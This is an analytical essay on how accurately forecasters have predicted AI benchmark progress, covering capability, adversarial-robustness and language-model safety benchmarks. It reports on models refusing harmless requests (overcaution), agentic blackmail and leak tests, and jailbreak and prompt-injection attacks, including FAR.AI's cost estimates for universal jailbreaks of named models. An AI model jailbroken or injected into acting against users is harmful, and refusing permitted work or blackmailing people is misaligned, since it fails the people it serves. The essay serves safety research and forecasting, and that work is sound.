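The first term measures calibration and the second mostly reflects accuracy. A model that assigns 60% confidence to its answers and is right 60% of the time scores 0.24. A model that assigns 99% confidence and is right 90% of the time gets a better score, about 0.10, even though it is overconfident and the first model isn't. On MMLU questions, performance on the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, but a measure based on the first term alone had a correlation of only 20.1%. A forecaster who knew only that a benchmark measured "calibration" could not tell which sort of progress to expect.

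On this view, she should ignore the safety label and ask whether the metric rises with general capability. If it does, as with TruthfulQA, she should forecast it much as she would MMLU. If it doesn't, she has no reason to expect a better language model to raise the score, and should look at that benchmark's own record.

### Can the correlations be trusted?

A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary that the same researchers posted online, objected that the correlations reflect the history of AI more than the benchmarks. Newer models tend to be more capable and may also have had more safety training, so the two scores could rise together without one causing the other. If developers started removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, scores on tests such as WMDP would begin to rise with capability too. The reader also noted that anyone could lower a correlation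 by choosing the right set of models.

One of the researchers largely agreed, and did not expect the correlations to hold for every later model, but defended them as a practical starting point for working out which safety problems would persist. The summary also says that TruthfulQA had been less closely tied to scale among weaker models, and predicts a similar change for sycophancy. This is awkward for forecasters, who need to know how a score will behave next year but have only the correlation among past models.

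Another reader pointed out that a correlation doesn't show how much scores change. More capable models could all rank higher on a test and still differ by only a point or two. A forecast of rapid progress would then be wrong, however high the correlation.

Later tests still give conflicting results on whether greater capability makes models safer. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long computer tasks, reports that models better at following instructions generally act more safely. It excludes attempts where the agent failed to carry out the task, so higher completion rates alone don't explain the result. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether agents use dangerous abilities when given the chance, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of the models in blind comparisons.

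The link between capability and safety scores is also weak among some of the newest models. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) scored 15 models on applying human rights to situations in people's lives. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. GPT-6.1 Sol led on capability by 0.54, but on avoiding harm it was barely ahead of Kimi K2.6, whose capability score was 1.06 lower.

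The most direct update is *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), which studied models released in 2024 and 2025. It built a capability score from MMLU and the graduate-level science questions in GPQA. The score's correlation was +0.60 with success at customer service tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and +0.08 with resisting jailbreaks.

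The two safety correlations changed when Wang and colleagues added more models. The correlation for blackmail and leaks went from −0.44 across 21 models to −0.16 across 40, and the one for jailbreaks went from +0.08 to +0.34 across 41. The samples are still too small to rule out chance as the cause of either change. In an earlier comparison of two safety tests, an apparent trade-off of −0.64 among seven models had disappeared by the time there were 18. A forecaster who sorts benchmarks by correlation may therefore sort them wrongly unless she uses a large, recent set of models.

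A model can also appear safe because it is incompetent. AgentHarm, one of the tests Wang and colleagues used, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails gets a better score than one that succeeds. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that was among the weakest on GPQA, had the best score of the 18 models. A more capable successor that was just as willing to do harm could score worse because it succeeded more often.

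A benchmark's correlation with capability also doesn't determine how wrong forecasts of it will be. A benchmark that doesn't follow capability may still improve quickly because people work on it. And if its scores don't improve, forecasters will be wrong only if they expected them to. In the contest, the crowd expected gains of between 3.8 and 7.3 points on MATH, MMLU and CIFAR-10, but the actual gains ranged from zero to 43.4. A crowd that expected about the same moderate progress on every benchmark would produce this pattern of errors without holding any particular belief about safety.

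### Where the three views disagree

The contest results can't show whether forecasters overrate safety progress or whether their errors depend on whether a benchmark rises with general capability. Both views fit the results because MATH and MMLU are capability benchmarks that rise with general capability, while robust accuracy is labeled a safety benchmark and probably doesn't rise with it. The pattern may also be due to chance.

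The explanations differ first on whether forecasters still underpredict capability. A lasting asymmetry of the kind Bensinger described requires that they do. If the dividing line is capability, the errors should shrink once forecasters learn how fast models improve, and could change sign if forecasters overcorrect. The argument from chance is compatible with a general bias towards caution, provided it affects safety benchmarks equally. In the AI Digest survey for 2025, which Epoch AI helped to analyze, respondents underpredicted the result on OSWorld and overpredicted the one on SWE-bench Verified, which suggests that forecasters no longer always underpredict capability.

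Robustness to altered images is a poor test between the two views that expect a pattern, because both imply disappointing results. If the argument from chance is right, further robustness results will land both above and below forecasts, and they will be no more likely to fall short than capability results are.

Forecasts of truthfulness scores separate the three explanations more clearly. If people overrate progress on anything that matters for safety, results on TruthfulQA should fall below the forecasts. If TruthfulQA follows general capability, as Ren and colleagues found, its results should beat the forecasts whenever forecasters underrate capability. And if the contest's pattern arose by chance, forecasting errors on TruthfulQA should not differ systematically from those on other benchmarks.

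The last disagreement is about whether the errors arise because forecasters are too hopeful about safety research or because they wrongly expect every score to rise as models get better. Prieto's results on supercomputers and paper counts suggest that forecasters can overpredict without having hopes about safety, but the results don't rule out that such hopes contributed to the robustness error. Either explanation would be a reason to lower forecasts for robust accuracy, but only excessive hope would be a reason to lower them for TruthfulQA as well.

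## Do forecasters still underrate capability progress?

After Google announced Minerva, anyone who followed AI benchmarks knew how large a jump in capability could be. About two weeks later, in July 2022, Steinhardt published his forecasts of the MATH and MMLU records for June 30, 2023. The crowds on Metaculus and Hypermind were also forecasting both records.

### The year after Minerva

| Benchmark | Crowd | Median forecast, July 2022 | Result, June 2023 | Signed error (points) | Signed error (log-odds) |
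|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Metaculus | 74% | 69.6% | −4.4 | −0.22 |
| MATH | Hypermind | 64.1% | 69.6% | +5.5 | +0.25 |
| MMLU | Metaculus | about 83% | 86.4% | +3.4 | +0.26 |
| MMLU | Hypermind | 72.5% | 86.4% | +13.9 | +0.88 |

The Metaculus errors were small and went in opposite directions. Steinhardt's forecasts were close to the Metaculus crowd's and about as accurate. The MATH result fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th.

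Hypermind's participants could revise their forecasts until August 14, a month longer than Steinhardt had, and their range for MATH contained the result. The MMLU result was far outside their distribution, as it had been the year before. Steinhardt had already written in July that their MMLU forecast looked too low. Chinchilla held the record at 67.5%, but Minerva did far better on the science and mathematics questions. Steinhardt calculated that a model combining the strengths of both would score 74.2%, more than Hypermind's crowd expected for the following June.

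Steinhardt got close on MATH by combining several rough estimates. The record had been rising by about 2.9 points a month, which would have taken it to 85.1%. But progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after an early jump, so he assumed 60% of that pace and got 71%. He also listed improvements that researchers could still make, and gave a 12% chance that nobody would make significant progress all year. Most of the improvements on his list happened. He forgot that newer models would learn from more data and that the next record holder might be worse than Minerva in some respects, but these oversights biased his forecast in opposite directions.

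### Forecasts made years ahead

The MATH record stood at 94.8% on January 1, 2025, close to the crowd's last-minute forecast on Barnett's Metaculus question. Forecasts made years earlier were much lower. In 2021, Hypermind's crowd expected 52% by June 2025, an error of +2.8 in log-odds. In July 2022, the Metaculus crowd expected 88% by June 2025, an error of at least +0.9, since the record was already higher six months before that date. The same crowd's MATH forecast for 2023 had been slightly too high.

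The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides more forecasts with long lead times. Participants made predictions between June and October 2022, and 38 of the 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to outcomes that AI systems later achieved. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long passages. The last outcome is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

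| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these figures are the probabilities of scoring at least that high, the MMLU result fell at about the 93rd percentile for superforecasters and the 75th for experts. All four results were better than either group expected, but the experts' error on QuALITY was trivial. The four results are also closely related, because better language models score higher on the three mathematics and language tests, and the olympiad systems came out of the same line of work.

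The superforecasters erred partly because they hadn't caught up with the news. In the tournament's first round, they gave only a 5% chance that the MATH record for 2024 would exceed 55%. Minerva scored 50.3% at about the time their answers were due. They raised their forecasts in the final round, though not by enough. Some of the experts may have done better simply because they heard about Minerva sooner.

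Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not underrating technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

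The climate results also make the experts' record on AI look less impressive. In both fields, experts expected more progress than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The AI experts may have known more about AI, or may just have been more hopeful about the technology they worked on. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

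Individual participants also failed to beat two very simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Both algorithms did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change algorithm and no evidence that it beat the trend algorithm. These comparisons cover every subject in the tournament, not just AI. On the AI benchmarks, scores rose further than participants expected, so predicting no change would have produced even larger errors.

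### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Forecasts for 2025 were much closer on benchmarks. The table shows the median forecasts of the AI Digest survey's 421 respondents, taken from Epoch AI's analysis. Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the actual result, and the last column shows how many of those ranges did. Cybench consists of tasks from professional hacking competitions.

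| Question | Value when the survey began | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
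| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

For the four benchmarks scored as percentages, the average error is +0.27 in log-odds. The errors run from −0.55 on SWE-bench Verified to +1.03 on Cybench, so an average of this size could easily come from chance. Respondents' ranges were also about right, with an average of 81% containing the result across the five benchmarks. However, only about a third of respondents gave usable ranges, and they were probably the more careful ones.

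The most accurate forecast in the table was partly lucky. On December 20, 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast from before the announcement was around 30% too low, and the median from after it was around 10% too high. The pooled median was almost perfect. The later respondents seem to have expected more jumps like o3's. So did Epoch AI's analyst, who had thought in May that the score would clearly exceed 50% by December.

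On Cybench, some respondents cited the difficulty of the tasks as a reason for caution and did not extrapolate from earlier scores. Others expected AI companies not to publish high scores, because skill at hacking might attract unwelcome scrutiny. A forecaster could make this second error while judging the models' abilities correctly. The OSWorld error is also hard to interpret, because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the forecast and the result refer to somewhat different tests.

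Respondents underestimated revenue more than any other measure. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date because OpenAI's part of it came from August 2024. The true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, and the companies reached $30.4 billion. Public concern about technology, by contrast, rose much less than respondents expected.

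### Forecasts of dangerous capability

Four other questions in the survey look like forecasts about safety. OpenAI grades its models as low, medium, high or critical on several kinds of risk, and respondents estimated the chance that each grade would rise during 2025. They gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy (which includes a model's ability to avoid being shut down), and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three grades rose. OpenAI dropped the fourth category, persuasion, in April, so that question could not be resolved.

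These grades measure dangerous capability. To move from medium to high on weapons, a model had to help an expert devise a new kind of threat, or help someone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, create a known one. Many respondents doubted that models would produce anything truly novel, and as far as Epoch AI's writer knew, they were right. But they also didn't expect models to give novices meaningful help, which GPT-5.2 seems to have done.

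A higher grade is bad news for safety, but it doesn't measure whether safeguards work or whether researchers have made models more reliable. The 30% forecast therefore belongs with the capability forecasts that were too low. Counting it as a disappointing safety result would add false evidence for the asymmetry. The forecast also concerns a single event that respondents considered unlikely but far from impossible, and the grade depends on OpenAI's own judgment.

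### Who answered the survey

The respondents were unusual among people who forecast AI, and even among people who work on it. Nearly three quarters had professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Ninety percent expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2040. Three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

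Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later. Their predictions were slightly less accurate, but chance could explain the difference (*p* = 0.39).

Three staff members of the AI Futures Project show the same pattern. The group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than people within a few years. According to its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the three finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 ranked respondents. They did well on Cybench, where most people were too cautious. Their worst results came from expecting too much progress, on SWE-bench Verified for one and on RE-Bench for the other two.

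### Into 2026

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has forecast AI progress for years, came third in the survey. She wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that her benchmark forecasts, registered a week before o3, had been somewhat too high. FrontierMath was the only benchmark she underestimated. Her revenue forecast of $17 billion was too low, by about as much as the median respondent's. Cotra noted that this was the reverse of the conventional wisdom that people underrate benchmark progress and overrate practical use.

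Cotra's forecasts for 2026 have missed in the other direction. One was about the "time horizon" of AI models, a measure calculated by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. In mid-January the longest was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours.

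By February, METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. Cotra, who had since joined METR, raised her guess for December to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). METR may not be able to check that guess. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 already ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours and the model could solve 14 of them at least some of the time.

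Cotra also forecast whether AI systems would be able to do ten particular tasks by the end of the year. She gave each of five easier tasks about an 80% chance and each of five harder ones about 20%, so she expected them to manage about five of the ten. By mid-August, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026), they had beaten a Pokémon game and solved every problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. They could probably also write a passable visual novel and had arguably done mathematics worthy of a leading journal, but they were far from being able to organize a wedding for 100 guests.

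Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. That may be right, but two clear successes and two probable ones, with more than four months left, is also close to what she would expect if her probabilities were accurate. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a broader measure that combines 37 benchmarks into one score, was also roughly on schedule. It stood at 154 in January, and she forecast 169 for December. It was at 161 when the AI Futures Project published its second-quarter update.

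In early 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that the quantities it had predicted in its *AI 2027* scenario were changing at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gave 75%, but seven of them concerned computing power, so the group preferred to average by category. By its second-quarter update, the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, although the group had dropped some older predictions in the meantime. Both estimates mean that change was slower than the scenario predicted. But the group also wrote in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI coding agents had improved faster than it expected over the previous three to five months.

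### The expert panel

Broader groups of experts still forecast low. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, introduced a monthly survey of 339 computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work at AI companies. In its first waves, in 2025, the median expert expected AI systems to score 75% on FrontierMath's three lower tiers by 2030. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more. By mid-June 2026, traders in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI* gave a 99% chance that the score would reach 80% that year. (Manifold is a site where people bet on forecasts with play money.)

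The panel's shorter-term forecasts were also too low. Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, the panelists forecast the top score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the jump was smaller than it sounds. The test had 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had each solved only one, but together they had solved three different problems.

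In April and May 2026, the panelists forecast METR's time horizon again, this time for tasks on which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed.

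Reviews published partway through 2026 will be skewed toward underpredictions, though, because a year-end forecast is proven too low as soon as a record passes it but can't be proven too high until the year is over. The AI Digest survey for 2026, which closed on January 25, will be a fairer test because all its questions resolve at the end of the year.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

One question from that survey already has a result. In July 2025, Epoch AI added a much harder fourth tier to FrontierMath, on which the best model at launch scored 6.25%. In October, traders in Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* gave a 50% chance to a best score between 10% and 20% by the end of 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro later scored 19%.

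Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* used the survey's question, which asked what the record would be at the end of 2026. In February 2026, the median bet was about 64%. By early May, when the record was 42%, the median had risen only to about 68%, and traders gave a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more. Less than five months later, in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. The May median was about 30 points too low, even though the traders were betting on AI for fun and presumably followed it closely.

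Some of the forecasting error came from the test itself. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records a major revision on June 12 that corrected 12 of the tier's 50 problems and removed seven. If most of those 19 problems could not be answered correctly before, even a perfect mathematician might have scored little more than 60% on the old version. The revision changed the highest achievable score after traders had placed their bets. A few days later, Manifold traders put the chance of a score of at least 80% at 98.9%. Metaculus annulled the Tier 4 part of a similar question with a September deadline, *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*.

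Forecasters have not underestimated AI on everything in mathematics. Epoch AI also keeps a list of unsolved research problems. On Metaculus' *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems*, the crowd thought AI would most likely have solved at most one of them by May 1, 2026, which was correct.

### Has the bias shrunk?

The fairest comparison is between forecasts of benchmark scores made about a year ahead or less.

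| Forecasters | Result date | Benchmarks | Average signed error (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021 | June 2022 | 3 | +0.83 |
| Hypermind, 2022 | June 2023 | 2 | +0.56 |
| Metaculus, 2022 | June 2023 | 2 | +0.02 |
| AI Digest survey | December 2025 | 4 | +0.27 |

The later average errors are all smaller than the first, but most of the first came from Minerva's result on MATH. Without MATH, the June 2022 average was +0.28, almost the same as in the AI Digest survey three and a half years later. Forecasts after 2022 look better mainly because no jump that large occurred on the benchmarks people were forecasting. The Tier 4 result shows that such jumps can still happen.

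Forecasters have learned from past errors, but unevenly. By 2022 the Metaculus crowd expected MATH scores that would have seemed absurd a year earlier. In March 2026, traders in Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026* expected METR's measure to double about every four months, whereas since 2019 it had taken slightly more than six months to double. But Hypermind's crowd missed MMLU by twice as much in log-odds the second time, and even after three years of published misses, the panel's experts forecast a LiveCodeBench Pro score below one that was reached within weeks. People also seem to overreact to the latest surprise, as respondents did after o3.

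Lead time matters at least as much. In July 2022, the Metaculus crowd's forecasts for the following June had almost no average error, but its MATH forecast for 2025 was much too low. The tournament's forecasts looked worse than the AI Digest survey's, but they were for two or three years ahead, while the survey's covered a year at most. A small underestimate of the yearly rate of progress would be hard to notice after one year but obvious after three. The forecasts that matter most for safety policy are for five or ten years ahead, so accuracy at one year is only limited evidence that they will be right.

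The choice of participants probably accounts for much of the rest. The AI Digest respondents, who expected human-level machines soon, were about right on 2025. The expert panel's forecasts were too low on similar questions with a similar lead time, and superforecasters gave lower forecasts than experts in the tournament. Nobody has had the same people forecast the same benchmarks with the same lead time over several years, so the effects of learning, lead time and selection can't yet be separated. But the evidence rules out a fixed bias that applies to everyone. In 2025, Cotra and *AI 2027* overestimated progress on most benchmarks, so raising every capability forecast would have made theirs less accurate.

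## Forecasts of adversarial robustness

The Hypermind crowd's forecast of robust accuracy for June 2022 was 3.8 points too high. Its forecasts for the next three years could be used to check whether the error persisted, but the later errors can't be calculated exactly without the forecast figures. Steinhardt's review of the first year gives those forecasts only as points on a chart, and his second review, *AI forecasting two years in*, scores MATH and MMLU. The robust accuracy actually achieved is public, however, and it sets the level that the forecasts could not exceed without being too high.

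### The record since 2021

The table gives the best RobustBench score at each of the contest's deadlines, based on an April 2026 copy of the leaderboard. The 2023 and 2024 records come from papers presented at conferences in July, but both papers were online before the end of June.

| Date | Best robust accuracy | Gain since the previous deadline (points) | Gain (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 66.6% | 0 (since August 2021) | 0 |
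| June 2023 | 70.7% | +4.1 | +0.19 |
| June 2024 | 73.7% | +3.0 | +0.15 |
| June 2025 | 73.7% | 0 | 0 |

The crowd's overprediction almost certainly persisted into June 2025, when the record was only 3.3 points above the 70.4% that the crowd had forecast for June 2022. The crowd had expected 3.8 points of progress in the first ten months, and would have avoided overpredicting 2025 only if it expected no more than 3.3 points in the next three years, which seems unlikely. As an illustration, if it expected another 3.8 points in each of those years, its forecast for June 2025 was 81.8%, which gives an error of −8.1 points, or −0.47 in log-odds.

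The later errors would not be independent evidence, because a forecaster whose first forecast is too high tends to make later ones too high as well. In the second and third years, the record rose at about the pace the crowd had expected for the first year. A crowd that expected this pace every year would have been wrong mainly in the first and last years, when the record didn't change.

The crowd also had reason to expect progress, because robust accuracy had risen from 44.0% for the leaderboard's best entry from 2018 to 65.9% for its best from October 2020. Extending that trend would have given a larger gain than the 3.8 points the crowd forecast, so the crowd had already allowed for a slowdown. But the next record, in March 2021, was only 0.7 points higher, which was a warning sign.

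As of April 2026, the leaderboard's record and its newest entries both dated from 2024. Improving the score may have become very hard, or fewer people may have been trying.

### How a score can fall

RobustBench lists each classifier's robust accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known robust accuracy, which accounts for any stronger attack that researchers have tried on that classifier. It ranks classifiers by the best known robust accuracy.

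The leaderboard restricts the kinds of defense that can enter, according to its description as reproduced in the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms. For example, a classifier should not behave randomly or run an optimization loop (a search repeated for every image). Such features often make the usual attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust. The maintainers also invite outside researchers to design attacks for particular defenses, because developers might otherwise tune their classifiers to AutoAttack.

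MeanSparse, a 2024 entry, is an add-on for trained classifiers. It appeared to raise robust accuracy under AutoAttack but lowered it under a stronger attack. Combined with the classifier that holds the record, it scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, 1.6 points above the original classifier, and 73.10% under the stronger attack, 0.6 points below the original. Combined with a classifier that had a score of 71.07%, it scored 72.08% at first and 68.94% after further testing.

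Revisions this large are rare. Only four of the 98 defenses on the leaderboard have lost more than one point, but two of those four initially scored high enough to set a record. The answer to a question about the state of the art depends on the highest score, which is more likely than most to be a mistake.

One of these revisions affected the result of the 2021 contest. A defense presented at a conference in December 2021 scored 71.28% under AutoAttack but only 64.20% after a further attack. If no one had run the further attack, the contest would have counted the first figure, and the result for June 2022 would have been 0.9 points above the crowd's forecast instead of 3.8 points below it. All four benchmarks would then have beaten their forecasts, and the contest would have provided no evidence that people overrate progress in safety. The lower figure is the better measure of robustness,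 so progress did fall short of the forecast.

### A ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) set the current record in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, where they also asked how much higher the score could go. They studied adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from images that an attacker has already altered. They measured how robust accuracy depends on the size of the classifier, the number of training images, and the quality of the artificial images added to the real ones. From these measurements they derived the first scaling laws for adversarial training, which are formulas that predict how well a classifier would do if it were larger or trained on more images.

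The laws showed that earlier record holders had used more computing power than their robustness required. With a more efficient balance, Bartoldson and colleagues beat the previous record using 20% less computation to train the classifier and 70% less to run it. Their best classifier, trained on an extra 300 million artificial images, reached about 74%, a gain of about three points. It classified 93.7% of unaltered images correctly, about one point less than an ordinary classifier.

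The same laws predict that robust accuracy will rise slowly and then level off near 90%, so Bartoldson and colleagues consider it impractical to beat their record by a wide margin through scale alone. A new training method could do better than predicted, because the laws describe only methods that researchers have measured.

Bartoldson and colleagues then showed people the altered images that had fooled their best classifier. From this small test, they estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%. CIFAR-10 photographs are tiny, and even within the 8/255 limit some altered images no longer match their original labels. The benchmark still counts a classifier's answer as wrong if it differs from the original label, even though the answer may correctly describe the altered image.

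If 90% is the highest achievable score, ordinary log-odds understate progress near the top. A forecaster can correct for this by replacing the 1 in the formula with 0.9:

ln(*p* / (0.9 − *p*)).

On this scale, the rise from 66.6% to 73.7% is 0.47 instead of 0.34, so progress looks faster, and the crowd's error for June 2022 grows slightly, from −0.18 to −0.23. The crowd had no estimate of the ceiling in 2021.

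Real attackers have no reason to keep their changes within 8/255, and Metaculus' *When will image recognition be made robust against unrestricted adversaries?* drops that limit. The median forecast of its 77 participants was August 25, 2026, and the middle half of the crowd's distribution ran from July 2024 to July 2029. The median date has passed, and the best classifier on CIFAR-10 still fails on more than a quarter of the images even when changes stay within 8/255. Robustness to every kind of alteration is therefore very unlikely to have been achieved by the median date. If it wasn't, the median was too optimistic, but a date in 2027 or 2028 would still fall within the middle half of the distribution.

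### Predictions about language models

Attacks on language models take two main forms. In a jailbreak, a user tries to make the model do something it is supposed to refuse, such as help build a weapon. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user plants instructions in material the model will read, such as an email, and the model follows them against the user's interests.

Dated forecasts about either are scarce, and most concern when someone will solve the problem. None predicts a benchmark score, so none has a signed error to compare with the error on CIFAR-10.

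The boldest forecast came from Davidad, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In mid-2024, persuaded by a new defense, he said publicly that he expected jailbreaks to be solved by the end of the year. By "solved" he meant roughly that a company could offer a model with dangerous abilities to the public and be reasonably certain that users would not access those abilities. That did not happen by his deadline, and a year later UK government testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tried.

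In December 2024, the 95 traders in Manifold's market *Will 'jailbreaks' in large language models be solved in principle* gave a 4% chance of yes. They were right, but the forecast was easy with only weeks to go. The rules were also loose, because the answer would be yes if three respected experts declared the problem solved in principle. One trader pointed out that Davidad and the market's creator were both on the list of possible experts and had both bet on yes. The creator offered to sell his shares.

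Comments on the market show why a hopeful forecast seemed reasonable that year. One participant reported that three models were still unbroken in a jailbreaking competition with about 500 registrants. Someone also commented that language models looked much easier to make robust than image classifiers. But a model that is hard to jailbreak because it refuses almost everything is not very useful, and someone replied that the unbroken models also refused harmless requests, such as one for instructions on growing roses.

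Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on AI systems, collected forecasts more systematically. His *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024) posed about 30 questions that anyone could answer. Half asked for the probability of an event, and half asked for a range that the respondent was 90% sure would contain the answer. Carlini promised to email respondents every January from 2026 to 2030 to show how their predictions were doing.

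Manifold's *Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking* is a market on one of his questions. Anybody can download and run an open-weight system. To count as reliable, a leading open-weight system must have been available for a while without researchers publishing a way to break it, and people must generally agree that it is hard to attack. It need not be perfect, and the question compares the standard with the security of ordinary software such as Linux or Chrome.

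In September 2025, traders gave a 22% chance that such a system would exist by January 2026, 51% by January 2027 and 83% by January 2030. No system met the standard by the first date. With the outcome counted as 0, the error is −0.22, but an event with a 22% chance should fail to happen about four times in five. The 51% forecast will be a better test. Less than a month before its deadline, it looks much too high, because even the best-protected closed models can still be broken in some tests. However, only seven people had traded, too few to treat the market as a crowd forecast.

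People who work on these attacks seem to have been less hopeful. For *ICLR 2025 Prompt Injection Poll*, Jagielski (2025) asked 22 researchers at a machine learning conference in spring 2025, most of whom worked on AI security or privacy, for the worst outcome of prompt injection they expected that year. The most popular answers were that an attack would lead an AI coding tool to write malicious code, or would leak private data. Jagielski remembered only one person mentioning defenses, and took the others' silence as an implicit prediction that nobody would have a complete solution in 2025, which turned out to be correct.

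One participant guessed that prompt injection would cause less than $10 million of damage by the end of 2025, and another that no real attack would appear in two major newspapers. These are forecasts of harm, which depends on how much access people give AI agents and whether criminals have easier options, as well as on robustness. Years with little harm would therefore not show that the models had become robust.

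The same problem affects questions about larger risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a wave of the expert panel that covered catastrophes, smaller harmful events, losses from cybercrime, and government restrictions on AI models. Safeguards affect all of these outcomes, but so do many other factors, so a forecast of cybercrime losses cannot substitute for a forecast of how well a model resists attack.

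### What tests of language models show

The best-protected models now take much more effort to attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, looks for universal jailbreaks, which are general ways around a model's safety rules. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable report finds* (2025) reports that the time the institute's testers needed to find one rose from minutes in earlier tests to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase. However, protection varied between companies, and the institute got past the safeguards of every system it tested.

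The 40-fold increase in the time needed for an attack was fast even compared with the growth in capability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. At that rate, a 40-fold increase would take about three and a half years, and the institute had been testing models for only about two. The comparison is crude, since hours of work by one team of testers and performance on a task measure different things. Safeguards also started from almost nothing. When an attack takes minutes, a few sensible precautions can make it take many times longer, and the next 40-fold increase may be much harder to achieve.

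FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, measures a model's robustness by how much money an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology or hacking. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it tested four leading models with several hundred thousand prompts and estimated this amount for an attacker using FAR.AI's tools.

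| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for every area tested; $24 for hacking alone |

The costs assume an attacker who makes little effort. Against some models, an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also held back some kinds of attack, so the two models that resisted every attack it tried may still be vulnerable to others.

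A forecast of state-of-the-art robustness covers only the best-protected model, which on these figures is at least 240 times as expensive to break as the worst. Attackers can choose the worst model, so a forecaster could correctly predict that the robustness record will improve quickly and still overestimate how much safer the public will be. Capability is different because users who want the most capable model can choose it.

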